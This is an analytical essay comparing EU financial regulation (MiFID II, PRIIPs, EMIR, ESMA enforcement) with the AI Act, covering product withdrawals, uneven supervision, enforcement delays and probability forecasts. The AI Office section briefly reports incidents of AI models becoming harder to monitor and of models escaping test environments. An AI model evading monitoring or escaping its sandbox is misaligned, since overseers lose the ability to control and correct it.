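- A product never launches when a company sells it elsewhere but keeps it out of the EU. Nobody keeps a register of products that didn't arrive, so the evidence is usually the company's own statement, and the company may have other motives for making it. Comparing the number of launches inside and outside the EU, before and after the law, would be a better test.
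- A company delays a launch when EU customers get the product later than others. Many companies launch at home first, so only a gap longer than their usual one counts against the law.
- A service shrinks when firms still offer it but provide less of it. Researchers need a measure of quantity, and a comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

The SFDR funds that changed category fit none of these, because investors could still buy them.

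### How MiFID II shrank investment research

The best-measured case is a shrinking service, research on listed companies. Banks and brokers employ "sell-side" analysts, who forecast these companies' earnings and recommend buying or selling their shares. The analysts' main readers are asset managers, who invest other people's money. Before 2018, the brokers that carried out a manager's trades usually supplied this research without a separate charge and recovered the cost through trading commissions, which came out of the clients' money. A manager could therefore choose brokers for their research, and its clients never saw what that research cost them.

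MiFID II ended this arrangement on 3 January 2018. Managers had to pay for research separately from trading, out of their own profits or from a budget agreed with clients. They also had to show that external research improved their investment decisions, a requirement that didn't apply to research by their own staff.

Most managers chose to pay for research themselves, according to *Research unbundling and market liquidity* (Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023). Research that had seemed free now reduced their profits, so they bought less. The paper cites the UK regulator's finding that research budgets fell by about 20 to 30 percent.

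Researchers measured the effect on supply by counting the analysts who publish earnings forecasts for a company. Most used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group the law didn't affect from the change in the group it did. In an invented example, the average European company goes from 7.0 analysts to 6.4 while the average American one goes from 8.0 to 7.9. The estimated effect is a loss of 0.5 analysts per European company, because each would presumably have lost 0.1 without the law.

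*The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) compared companies in 30 European countries with American and Canadian ones. *Should information be sold separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) and *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2019) compared EU companies with American ones. Fu and colleagues looked only at the UK, then still an EU member, and compared London's Main Market with AIM, its market for smaller companies. The percentage for Guo and Mota comes from *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020), Columbia Business School's summary of their study.

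| Study | Comparison | Change in analysts per company |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Europe with the US and Canada, 2015 to early 2019 | Down 0.44, or 6 percent |
| Guo and Mota | EU with the US | Down 7.7 percent |
| Lang and colleagues | EU with the US, 2015 to 2018 | Down about 10 percent |
| Fu and colleagues | London's Main Market with AIM, 2015 to 2020 | Main Market down about 12 percent, AIM up 6.3 percent |

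The three transatlantic studies agree closely, considering that their samples and periods differ. Lang and colleagues also found that coverage began to fall in the last quarter of 2017, just before the rule applied, which suggests that brokers were preparing for it. The UK figures describe what happened on each market but include no foreign comparison, so they are weaker evidence of the law's effect.

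AIM probably escaped the decline because its rules require every company to retain an approved adviser. That adviser often also acts as the company's broker and publishes research on it. Fu and colleagues also found that some analysts moved to smaller companies as demand for research on large ones fell. Even so, the average AIM company had only about 1.5 analysts, compared with eight or nine on the Main Market.

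The studies disagree about which companies lost the most analyst coverage. Guo and Mota, and Lang and colleagues, found the losses among larger companies, where one more analyst adds little. Fang and colleagues found heavier losses among less prominent companies. In their sample, 238 European companies that had at least one analyst in 2017 had none in 2018, and 10.4 percent of small companies lost all coverage, compared with 6.2 percent of the rest. The studies may disagree partly because they define "small" differently. Fang and colleagues adjusted company size for the number of analysts, so their small companies were small relative to the number of analysts covering them.

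### Better forecasts, less information

Research improved as the number of analysts fell, although less competition could have made it worse. Fang and colleagues tracked analysts who forecast the same company's earnings before and after the rule, and their errors shrank compared with those of analysts covering North American companies. Analysts now had to sell their reports to managers who could see the price, so they had more reason to be right. Guo and Mota found that research also improved because the less accurate analysts were more likely to quit.

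The evidence on quality is less solid than the evidence on numbers. Fang and colleagues found that share prices moved more when analysts issued recommendations, which suggests that investors found them more informative, but this result was no longer statistically significant in a matched sample. Lang and colleagues found that analysts became more likely to recommend buying and to issue earnings forecasts that companies could easily beat. Both habits please company managers, who give analysts valuable information.

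Lang and colleagues concluded that better individual forecasts didn't make up for the missing ones, leaving investors with less information overall about the average company. The gap between the buying and selling prices of its shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive. Fang and colleagues also found that shares became harder to trade, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from that test.

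Asset managers and companies replaced some of the lost research. Fang and colleagues compared lists of asset managers' staff from June 2017 and April 2019 and found that European managers had hired more in-house analysts relative to North American managers. These analysts also became more active in companies' conference calls. Their research stays private, so it helps large managers' clients but not small investors who relied on published forecasts. According to *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure*, EU companies also gave more thorough guidance about their future earnings, which reduced the damage to trading.

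### Why ESMA found less

ESMA's *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020) reported no significant difference in the number of analysts forecasting a company's earnings. In a 2021 paper also titled *MiFID II research unbundling*, ESMA researchers Amzallag, Guagliano and Lo Passo applied difference-in-differences to 5,727 companies in the EU and UK. They found that small and medium-sized companies had neither lost more analysts than large ones nor become relatively more likely to lose all coverage.

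The main reason for the difference is the comparison group. Amzallag and colleagues compared small European companies with large European ones, and MiFID II affected research on both. If every company had lost half an analyst, their method would have shown an effect of zero. They therefore measured whether small companies suffered more, which was what worried politicians, but not how much the rule reduced research in total.

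The median company had three analysts both before and after January 2018. But the median of a count like this usually moves in whole steps, so it can easily stay at three while the average falls by 0.44.

The third reason is that the study looks at a longer period. The number of companies losing all coverage had been rising since 2012, and the most heavily covered companies had been losing analysts for about as long. Amzallag and colleagues point to the growth of index funds, which have little use for research, and to lower trading commissions and better technology. About 140 EU companies lost coverage in 2017 and 270 in 2019, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to MiFID II.

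Comparing Europe with North America removes trends that both share, but not one that affected only Europe. Fang and colleagues checked for such a trend and found that coverage in the two regions had moved in parallel before 2018. Their design is therefore the better guide to the total effect, and a loss of roughly 6 to 10 percent is the most credible estimate. ESMA's stakeholder group later reviewed the literature in *SMSG advice on Research provisions* (2025) and linked the rule to a decline in coverage.

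Larger numbers in the press usually include the earlier decline. Bloomberg Law's *Epic MiFID U-Turn Leaves Shrunken Research Business in Its Wake* (2023) reported that European spending on research had fallen by almost a third since its peak in 2015, more than two years before the rule applied.

### Undoing the rule

The EU has loosened the rule twice. In 2021 it let managers pay for research and trading together again if the research concerned companies worth no more than €1 billion over the previous three years. Few used the option, because most didn't want to run two invoicing systems, according to McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling*. The exemption also covered only smaller companies, although most of the studies had found the largest losses elsewhere.

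The European Commission acknowledged in its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026) that the decline did not slow. A 2024 directive therefore removed the €1 billion limit. Since 6 June 2026, managers have been able to choose joint or separate payment for research on any company, provided they tell clients which they use and assess the quality of the research every year. The detailed rules were late again. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II Commission Delegated Directive amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026), they appeared in the Official Journal on 2 June and entered into force on 22 June, 16 days after member states were supposed to apply them.

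Bloomberg Law's *MiFID U-Turn Sets Up Game of Chicken Over Research Charges* (2025) found few signs that managers would go back to charging clients for research. A manager who has paid for research since 2018 would have to explain to clients why they should bear the cost again, while a competitor might go on paying it. Eight years of separate payment have changed budgets, staffing and clients' expectations, and a new directive can't quickly reverse that. If the AI Act drives out a kind of product, amending the Act later may not bring it back.

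### American funds that European savers can't buy

The EU's PRIIPs regulation led to a clear case of withdrawal. Since January 2018, platforms have had to give small investors a key information document before selling them a packaged investment. Most American exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and usually track an index, had no such document, so platforms stopped selling them to ordinary customers. These included SPY, then the largest ETF in the world at $270 billion. Investors who already owned it could keep or sell it, according to Bloomberg's *The Unforeseen Boost to Europe's ETFs as SPY No Longer an Option*.

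The best available numbers come from one British platform, Hargreaves Lansdown. According to *Expats hit as funds suspended over missing Priips documents* (Rach, 2018), it suspended about 900 ETFs and 240 investment trusts. Bloomberg described all of the roughly 1,200 funds as ETFs, which overstates the number of ETFs by about a third.

The trusts and the ETFs had different prospects. interactive investor's *Brokers delist investment trusts and ETFs in face of new rules* counted only 66 UK-listed trusts without a document. Other trusts had documents that hadn't yet reached the platform, so their suspension was a paperwork delay. Most of the ETFs were American and, according to the article, unlikely to return. Interactive Brokers' *PRIIPs Regulation*, a guide for its customers, still lists the restriction on any product without a document.

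This case is among the best evidence that a law caused a withdrawal, because sales to the small investors PRIIPs protects stopped when the rule began to apply. The law didn't ban the funds, but most of the companies behind them decided that the key information document it required wasn't worth producing.

Some US fund managers may have had no choice about leaving the EU retail market. *Restricted access to US ETFs for ordinary EU retail investors* (Jurzyca, 2021), a question from a member of the European Parliament to the Commission, cites the view that American law forbids the performance forecasts that PRIIPs requires. Commercial reasons also mattered. The manager of SPY told Bloomberg that it would soon have the cost data for the document PRIIPs requires, but it saw no point in producing one for funds it had registered only for professional investors in some European markets.

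State Street, the company behind SPY, had little to lose because it also sold a European fund tracking the same index. BlackRock offered one too, worth $26 billion, so savers could still invest in the same American companies. Jurzyca complained, however, that the American funds charge significantly lower fees. Rach noted a more specific problem for Americans living in Europe, who used the American funds to save for retirement at home.

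A similar process could remove some high-risk AI systems from the EU. A European distributor of an American recruitment tool will have to check that the provider has completed the conformity assessment, much as an investment platform checks for a key information document. A provider with only a few EU customers may decide that the assessment isn't worth doing. The exemption for systems already on the market will soften the effect at first, as the right to keep existing shares did for investors in SPY, but new customers will have fewer products to choose from.

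### AI products that reached the EU late or not at all

Technology companies have already kept several AI products out of the EU for a time. In these cases, the company or a regulator cited one or more of three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest platforms open their services to competitors; and the AI Act. The table sorts eight prominent cases from 2023 to 2025 by the law cited.

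| Product | What happened in the EU | Law cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Two months late, July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Nine months after Meta paused its launch, March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Five months late, March 2025 | DMA |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | Three months late, December 2025 | DMA |
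| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence excluded EU companies from September 2024 | EU regulation in general |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | Ten months late, May 2024 | None |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Under three months late, February 2025 | None |

Only the Llama models belong in the "never launches" group, at least for the period covered. ChatGPT was temporarily withdrawn in Italy, and the other six were delayed.

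The evidence for the law's role is strongest in the first three cases, because data protection authorities intervened publicly. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and Ireland's raised concerns with Google and Meta before their launches. For Apple Intelligence, the best evidence is that Apple allowed it on Macs in the EU but kept it off iPhones. The DMA's rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. We would expect this difference if the DMA drove the decision, but it doesn't prove that the DMA required the delay.

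The two cases without a named law are weaker evidence. OpenAI at first also kept Sora out of the UK, where the AI Act doesn't apply, and it was short of computing power when it launched Sora. Anthropic was a young company that expanded abroad in stages. Counting either case as damage from EU law would repeat the mistake of blaming MiFID II for a trend that began in 2012.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal Llama models from the EU, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute was about using Europeans' posts to train models, which is a matter for the GDPR. Meta kept the exclusion in the licence for Llama 4, its flagship model in April 2025.

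No company publicly blamed the AI Act for the gap in any of the eight cases. The evidence against the Act is more general. Meyers (2025) writes in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act, but names no product. In Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an American entrepreneur tells the author that he would keep his teaching software out of Europe because it would soon be illegal there. The software would adapt lessons to what each child had yet to learn.

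Outsiders can't check the entrepreneur's story, a common problem with evidence about products that never launch. The story also overstates what the law forbids. The AI Act treats software that steers pupils' learning as high-risk, so he could sell it after meeting the requirements. The prohibition covers inferring pupils' emotions, which such software doesn't need to do. But a founder who misunderstands the law may still decide not to expand to Europe, and Europeans then go without the product.

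The large developers' behaviour has been more reassuring. In August 2025, five days after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU as well as elsewhere.

### Whether Europeans lose out

The argument that withdrawal harms Europeans starts with productivity. Meyers attributes much of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States to American firms adopting new technology faster. Only 13.5 percent of European firms were using AI, according to the official statistics he cites. If the most useful tools arrive late, firms adopt them late, and products built on them can be delayed too. A company that couldn't use Meta's image models also couldn't build products on them, so the licence affected many more products than the models themselves.

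Small developers inside the EU may also give up. Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, describes a teacher who builds a weekly quiz that sets each pupil suitable homework. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. He thinks the Act might require the teacher to meet the duties for high-risk systems and, in a public school, to assess the quiz's effects on fundamental rights as well. That could take weeks of legal work, which is too much for a tool that takes minutes to make.

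Grimm's example is not clear-cut, because a quiz that follows fixed rules may not be an AI system, even if AI wrote the code, and Grimm says he isn't a lawyer. But he is right that working out which rules apply takes work. A teacher, unlike a large company, can't spread that work over millions of users. The loss would also go almost unnoticed, because nobody would report that the teacher had decided not to go ahead.

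Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the danger, because lawmakers fear that voters will blame them for missing products, and a threat to leave can win concessions whether or not the company means it. In May 2023, while Parliament was working on the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. When Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024, the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, took it as an admission that Apple would deploy AI only where it didn't have to allow competition.

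A rough calculation helps to separate serious threats from bluffs. A company gains by withholding a model if:

C + (p × F) > R

C is the extra cost of complying with EU law for that model, p is the chance of a fine, F is the size of the fine, and R is the profit the company gives up by staying out. For example, a hypothetical developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of 3 percent, or €600 million. A 10 percent chance of that fine adds €60 million to the expected cost. If the model would earn €1 billion in profit in the EU, the company should withhold it only if compliance costs more than €940 million, which is hard to believe.

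But R is often much smaller than a company's total EU profit, because a developer that withholds its newest model can keep selling the previous one. If most customers stay, R might be only €100 million, and withholding would pay once compliance cost more than €40 million. The formula also leaves out benefits of withholding that don't depend on the law, such as saving scarce computing power for other markets.

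The known cases fit this reasoning. Meta gave Llama away, so excluding EU companies cost it little direct revenue. Apple still sold iPhones in the EU without the new features, and State Street could sell European savers its other fund. A developer that earns its income from subscriptions to its best model would lose much more. A threat to leave is therefore most credible when the company can keep its EU customers anyway or has hardly any to lose. The second group includes foreign providers of specialised high-risk systems, whose absence few people would notice. The companies whose threats attract the most attention mostly have good reason to stay.

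### Forecast: a flagship model withheld over the AI Act

- **Question.** Will a leading developer withhold a flagship model from the EU for at least six months by 31 December 2028 and name the AI Act as a reason? A leading developer is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or another provider of a model with systemic risk. The flagship is the most capable model that the developer offers to the general public or releases for download, and it must be available in the United States throughout the six months. A public statement, licence or company filing must name the Act, though it need not be the only reason. A model that the company keeps from everyone doesn't count, and nor does a single missing feature.
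- **Base rate.** The company blamed the AI Act in 0 of the 8 cases in the table, which gives 10 percent under the rule of succession. This is the chance that a company will name the Act once it has withheld something, so it covers only part of the question. The eight cases are also prominent ones, and quieter delays may have had other causes.
- **Adjustments.** The strict definition takes off 8 points. Only Llama and Claude were flagships that stayed out of the EU for six months or more, and Anthropic has since become an established company there. The number of opportunities adds 5 points, since several developers will each release new flagships before the end of June 2028, the last date that leaves six months. Enforcement adds another 5. All eight cases came before the AI Office could fine model providers.
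- **Probability.** 12 percent. Most of that comes from models that developers release for download, because a company can exclude the EU in the licence and lose little income.

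## Uneven supervision and rare penalties

A company deciding whether to sell in the EU has to guess how likely a fine is. The law sets the maximum fine, but the likelihood depends on the authority in charge. In finance, national authorities have put very different amounts of effort into enforcing identical EU rules, and large penalties have been rare.

### Why enforcement differs between countries

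EU financial law usually makes the authority in a firm's home country its main supervisor. A fund manager authorised in Luxembourg can sell its funds in Germany, but it answers mainly to Luxembourg's authority. That authority may have fewer staff than its German counterpart, different powers under national law, or different priorities, such as how to divide staff time between checking derivatives reports and catching insider traders. Firms can consider these differences when they choose a home country, and a government that gets jobs and taxes from its financial centre has some reason not to be the strictest.

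An authority's powers on paper therefore say little about what it does. It may lack the staff to use them, its staff may open few investigations, and few investigations may end in a penalty. The number of fines in a year is roughly:

fines = firms × share that break the rules × share of those the authority catches × share of those it fines

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 firms. In the first, 200 firms break a rule, and the authority catches 10 percent of them and fines a quarter of those it catches. In the second, only 20 firms break the rule, and the authority catches them all and also fines a quarter. Both authorities impose five fines, although the first country has ten times as many offenders and a much weaker authority.

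### How ESMA graded the national authorities

ESMA tries to learn more than such totals show through peer reviews, which compare how national authorities do the same job. In 2019 it examined how six of them checked the quality of derivatives data under EMIR. The review covered each authority's general approach, its analysis of the data, and whether data quality was part of its wider supervision. Two authorities, including the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lagged behind the others on the last point, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review report on the quality of data reported under EMIR* (2019).

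The TRADE reported that the FCA got the lowest grade, red, in two of the three areas and amber in the third. This mattered beyond Britain because UK firms then held about half of all open contracts in EU repositories. ESMA also reviewed the authorities of Cyprus, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, and found these five "at very different stages of their supervisory journey" more than five years after firms had begun to report.

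In a 2024 follow-up review, ESMA reported "observable results and improvements", according to PostTrade 360's *ESMA data quality under EMIR improved but work must continue*. ESMA was partly judging itself, since it supervises the repositories, but the fall in faulty submissions after 2019 supports the claim. The review came ten years after the first EMIR reports.

Supervision is more even in some areas, such as clearing houses. ESMA (2025) found that their national supervisors had overall met its expectations on outsourcing and on governance within corporate groups. Clearing houses are few and large, and supervisors from several countries watch each one together in a "college". Most of the thousands of firms that report derivatives get less scrutiny.

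### Who imposes the penalties

ESMA also counts penalties. The table uses its *Sanctions and measures imposed in Member States in 2024* (2025) and, for the amount under EMIR, its *Sanctions and measures imposed in Member States in 2024 Snapshot* (2025). "Measures" include fines, bans and orders to stop an activity.

| Law | Measures in 2024 | Fines in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Market Abuse Regulation (insider dealing and manipulation) | 377 | €45.5 million |
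| MiFID II and its companion regulation | 294 | €44.5 million |
| Directive on managers of alternative funds | 209 | €5.5 million |
| Directive on ordinary investment funds | 47 | €3.3 million |
| EMIR | 16 | €0.1 million |
| SFTR (securities lending) | 0 | 0 |
| MiCA | 0 | 0 |

Across all the laws counted, authorities in 29 European countries imposed 975 measures, almost exactly as many as in 2023. Of these, 615 were fines, which totaled €100.2 million and averaged about €163,000. France and Germany accounted for 45 percent of that total, and a single German fine of almost €13 million, for weak controls on algorithmic trading, made up 13 percent. Hungary imposed the most measures, 182, followed by Greece with 93 and Italy with 84.

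These differences partly reflect national law. Some countries require an authority to impose a sanction when it finds a breach, while others let it choose. Some also penalise each violation separately when one act breaks several rules. But ESMA concluded that the differences don't always match the size of the industries the authorities supervise.

The UK offers a rough comparison from outside the EU. The FCA imposed only 27 fines in 2024, but they came to about €207 million, twice the total for the 29 countries. Some of the gap comes from the FCA's wider remit, since its total includes breaches of laws that ESMA's count leaves out.

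In 2024, national authorities together imposed €99,724 in fines under EMIR, less than 1 percent of what an average investment bank spent each year on regulatory reporting. A bank that considered only the fines would have had little reason to fix its data.

### How long the first penalty takes

A new law usually goes some years without a penalty. Three cases have fairly clear dates:

| Who had to comply | Supervision began | First penalty | Gap |
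|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | July 2011, under ESMA | June 2015, a €30,000 fine on DBRS | 4 years |
| Trade repositories | February 2014, under ESMA | March 2016, a €64,000 fine on DTCC's repository | 2 years |
| Crowdfunding platforms | November 2021, under national authorities | 2024, an order to stop a practice, without a fine | 2 to 3 years |

Even the first fines were small. DTCC's repository was fined roughly what a junior employee might cost for a year because it had been slow to give regulators access to derivatives data. Repositories existed to provide that access.

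Enforcement may be even slower under SFTR. No authority imposed a measure under it in 2024, although firms had been reporting since 2020 and the two sides of a transaction still often reported it differently. No authority imposed a measure under MiCA in 2024 either, but that is much weaker evidence of slow enforcement, because most of that law began to apply only in the last days of the year.

The newer kinds of financial supervision are a better guide to the delay than MiFID II, because the AI Act has no earlier directive to build on. MiFID II replaced one, so the authorities could carry on with existing work.

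### Moving supervision to an EU agency

For some firms, the EU responded to uneven supervision by making ESMA the supervisor instead of national authorities. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and a few large ones sell their ratings throughout Europe, so a national authority would see only part of the business. ESMA took over their supervision in 2011 and has supervised trade repositories since EMIR created that role.

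The change ended differences between countries for these firms because only one authority now decides. It also produced some larger penalties. ESMA fined one rating agency almost €2.2 million in 2024, 22 times the total that all national authorities imposed under EMIR that year. But the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, described ESMA's supervision of the agencies in the title of its 2015 report as "well established but not yet fully effective".

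The remedy was limited for trade repositories because ESMA could make them run better checks, but most of the errors came from the firms that sent the reports, and national authorities still supervised those firms.

The AI Act splits supervision between the AI Office and national authorities, which could cause a similar problem. If a recruitment tool discriminates because of a flaw in its underlying model, the national authority will see the harm first but will need the AI Office to order the model's developer to fix it.

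### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office took much less time to start using its powers over general-purpose models than ESMA took to impose its first fines. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after the powers took effect, and asked providers of the most advanced models additional questions about systemic risk.

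More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had skipped the Office's voluntary talks or hadn't published a summary of their training content. A provider can be fined just for giving a misleading answer.

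On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins (dpa-AFX 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

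The next step would be a formal investigation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing one into each company and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Both companies could rely on the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could avoid this obstacle by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

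The Office is also still writing some of its procedures. On 12 October, the Commission published draft rules for the AI systems the Office supervises directly, such as those built into very large platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Office would generally have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

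Staffing is a more lasting constraint. The Office's 36-person evaluation unit can read the replies of about 30 companies, but testing even a few frontier models independently would occupy much of the team. Hiring is also difficult, since private companies were offering up to ten times the Office's pay for technical jobs in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*.

In November 2026, several civil-society groups and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves. The second demand matters more, because without such checks the AI Office can punish little beyond what companies admit.

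### National authorities under the AI Act

Many governments were late in naming the authorities that will enforce most of the high-risk rules. They also had to notify the Commission of a single contact point by 2 August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some of the other 19 may have picked an authority without notifying the Commission, but a company with a question wouldn't have known whom to ask.

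Choosing a lenient home country will help an AI provider less than it helps a fund manager. Under EU product rules, a national authority can act against a system on sale in its own country wherever the provider is based. If Spain's authority finds that a French recruitment tool breaks the rules, it can restrict the tool in Spain. It must also alert the Commission and the other member states if the problem extends beyond Spain.

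Under this arrangement, each of the 27 authorities can leave a difficult case to the others, whereas in finance one home authority is clearly responsible, even if it does the job badly. A small country's authority has little reason to spend a year examining a tool sold across Europe when a larger neighbour might do it. Two years before the high-risk rules were first due to apply, the Centre for Future Generations expected this work to be daunting, especially for smaller member states, and warned of uneven enforcement.

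The authorities will also have a lot to read before they open any investigation, including incident reports and the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that certain organisations using high-risk systems must send them. The AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act, compared national experiences of market surveillance at its meeting on 18 November 2026. These comparisons could grow into something like ESMA's peer reviews, but ESMA's example suggests that results would take years.

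### Whether few fines mean that firms comply

ESMA warns against judging a supervisor by its fines. An authority can write to a firm's management, demand changes or issue a private warning, and none of these appear in ESMA's figures. Few fines may mean that firms obey the rules, or that supervisors correct problems privately.

EMIR allows a partial test of both explanations because ESMA measured report quality separately from penalties. Faulty reports were common, which contradicts the first explanation. Most of the firms in ESMA's sample improved after a supervisor contacted them, which is more consistent with the second. Fines were therefore not necessary for progress, though firms might have moved faster if they had expected any.

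Quiet correction works best when the authority can see the fault and check the repair. A financial supervisor can count the blank fields in a bank's reports before and after sending the bank a letter. An authority that writes to the provider of a recruitment tool would have to test the tool, and not just read the provider's reply, to know whether it now treats older applicants fairly. The AI Office has the same difficulty when a company says its models can no longer escape a test environment.

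The public is in an even worse position, because it cannot tell private warnings from inaction. Authorities could publish how many systems they tested, how many faults they found and how many the providers repaired, without naming anyone. Those figures would be a better measure of enforcement than the number of fines.

### Forecasts: the first fines

The first forecast concerns general-purpose models.

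- **Question.** Will the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act by 31 December 2028? Its published decisions will settle it. A fine of any size counts, including one for a misleading answer to a request for information.
- **Base rate.** The closing date is 29 months after the AI Office got its powers. A supervisor imposed its first fine that quickly in 1 of the 3 financial cases, the trade repositories, which gives 40 percent. With so few cases, one more early or late fine would change the figure considerably.
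- **Adjustments.** The Office's fast start adds 10 points, because it sent formal requests within weeks and may open investigations within six months. The length of the Commission's procedures takes off 10. It fined the social network X in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, two years after opening the case. At that pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would end just after the closing date. The dispute over whether the Act covers incidents during research takes off another 5, since it affects the two most advanced cases.
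- **Probability.** 35 percent.

The second forecast concerns high-risk systems under Annex III.

- **Question.** Will any authority or court in the EU fine a company or public body for breaching the AI Act's high-risk requirements by 31 December 2029? A published decision or an official statement will settle it, and the fine need not be final. Fines for prohibited practices don't count.
- **Base rate.** The closing date is 25 months after the duties start to apply. None of the 3 financial cases produced a fine that quickly, which gives 20 percent, but the trade repository fine missed the limit by about three weeks. If it counted, the estimate would be 40 percent, so the forecast starts halfway, at 30.
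- **Adjustments.** Any of 27 countries can produce the first fine, and the companies to supervise are far more numerous than rating agencies or repositories, which adds 10 points. The exemption for systems already on sale takes off 10, because for the first two years the rules will cover mainly new products. Late authorities take off 5, as financial supervisors already had staff and procedures when their new laws arrived. That leaves 25 percent if the date of 2 December 2027 holds. The 30 percent chance of another postponement takes off 7 more, since a fine by the end of 2029 would then be very unlikely.
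- **Probability.** 18 percent.

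## Whether the rules reduced the danger

Even if every firm complies with a law, the harm it was meant to prevent may be no less likely or severe. A bank can report every derivative on time and still take positions large enough to bring down its trading partners. Supervisors can measure compliance by counting late reports, but they have no similar way to count the crises that a law prevented.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

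Many post-crisis laws are meant to prevent rare events. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a banking crisis had a 4 percent chance of starting in any year and that a new law halved this to 2 percent. The chance of ten years without a crisis would be 82 percent if the law worked and 66 percent if it did nothing. Someone who initially thought the law had a 50 percent chance of working should therefore be only 55 percent sure that it worked after a decade without a crisis. Reaching 95 percent would take about 143 years without one.

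A crisis wouldn't settle the question either, because even the successful law leaves an 18 percent chance of one within ten years.

Evaluators use intermediate measures, which track the steps between the rule and the outcome. A rule on bank capital should leave banks with more capital, so that they can absorb larger losses and fail less often. An evaluator can check the first step in published accounts and the second in a simulated downturn, but has to infer the third. A measure close to the rule is easy to collect, but it is also the easiest for firms to improve without reducing the danger.

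### How a clearing house works

EMIR's clearing duty shows how far intermediate measures can go towards establishing whether a rule reduced danger. A derivative can run for decades, and if one party fails before the end, the other can lose whatever it was due to receive. In 2008 the insurer AIG couldn't meet its obligations on derivatives, and the US government rescued it partly because its failure would have hurt so many banks.

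A clearing house steps in after two traders have agreed a contract and replaces it with two contracts, one with each trader. Neither then depends on the other's survival. Suppose that bank A must pay bank B €100 million, B must pay bank C €90 million, and C must pay A €80 million. If all three contracts go through one clearing house, it can offset what each bank pays against what it receives:

| Bank | Must pay | Should receive | Net payment through the clearing house |
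|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 million | €80 million | Pays €20 million |
| B | €90 million | €100 million | Receives €10 million |
| C | €80 million | €90 million | Receives €10 million |

Without the clearing house, A's failure could cost B the full €100 million, and B might then be unable to pay C. With it, A's failure leaves a €20 million gap, which the clearing house has to fill.

The clearing house uses collateral to cover its losses when a trader fails. Each trader hands over "initial margin" at the start, which covers what the clearing house might lose while it closes a failed trader's positions. Every day the clearing house also collects "variation margin" from traders whose contracts have lost value and passes it to those whose contracts have gained. If the failed trader's collateral runs out, the clearing house can draw on a fund that all its members have paid into.

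The benefit shrinks if banks spread their contracts over several clearing houses, because A's debt at one can't offset its claim at another.

### How much trading moved

EMIR's clearing duty mainly covers standard interest-rate and credit contracts. It took effect for the largest dealers in June 2016 and for other firms later. The table shows the share of outstanding contracts, by value, that had gone through a clearing house. The 2017 figures come from the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA data analysis values EU derivatives market at €660 trillion*, the 2018 figures from ESMA, and the later ones from ESMA's *EU Derivatives Markets 2023* (2023).

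| Date | Interest-rate derivatives | Credit derivatives | UK firms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 40 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
| End of 2017 | 58 percent | 27 percent | Yes |
| End of 2018 | 63 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
| End of 2020 | 71 percent | 41 percent | No |
| End of 2022 | 77 percent | 45 percent | No |

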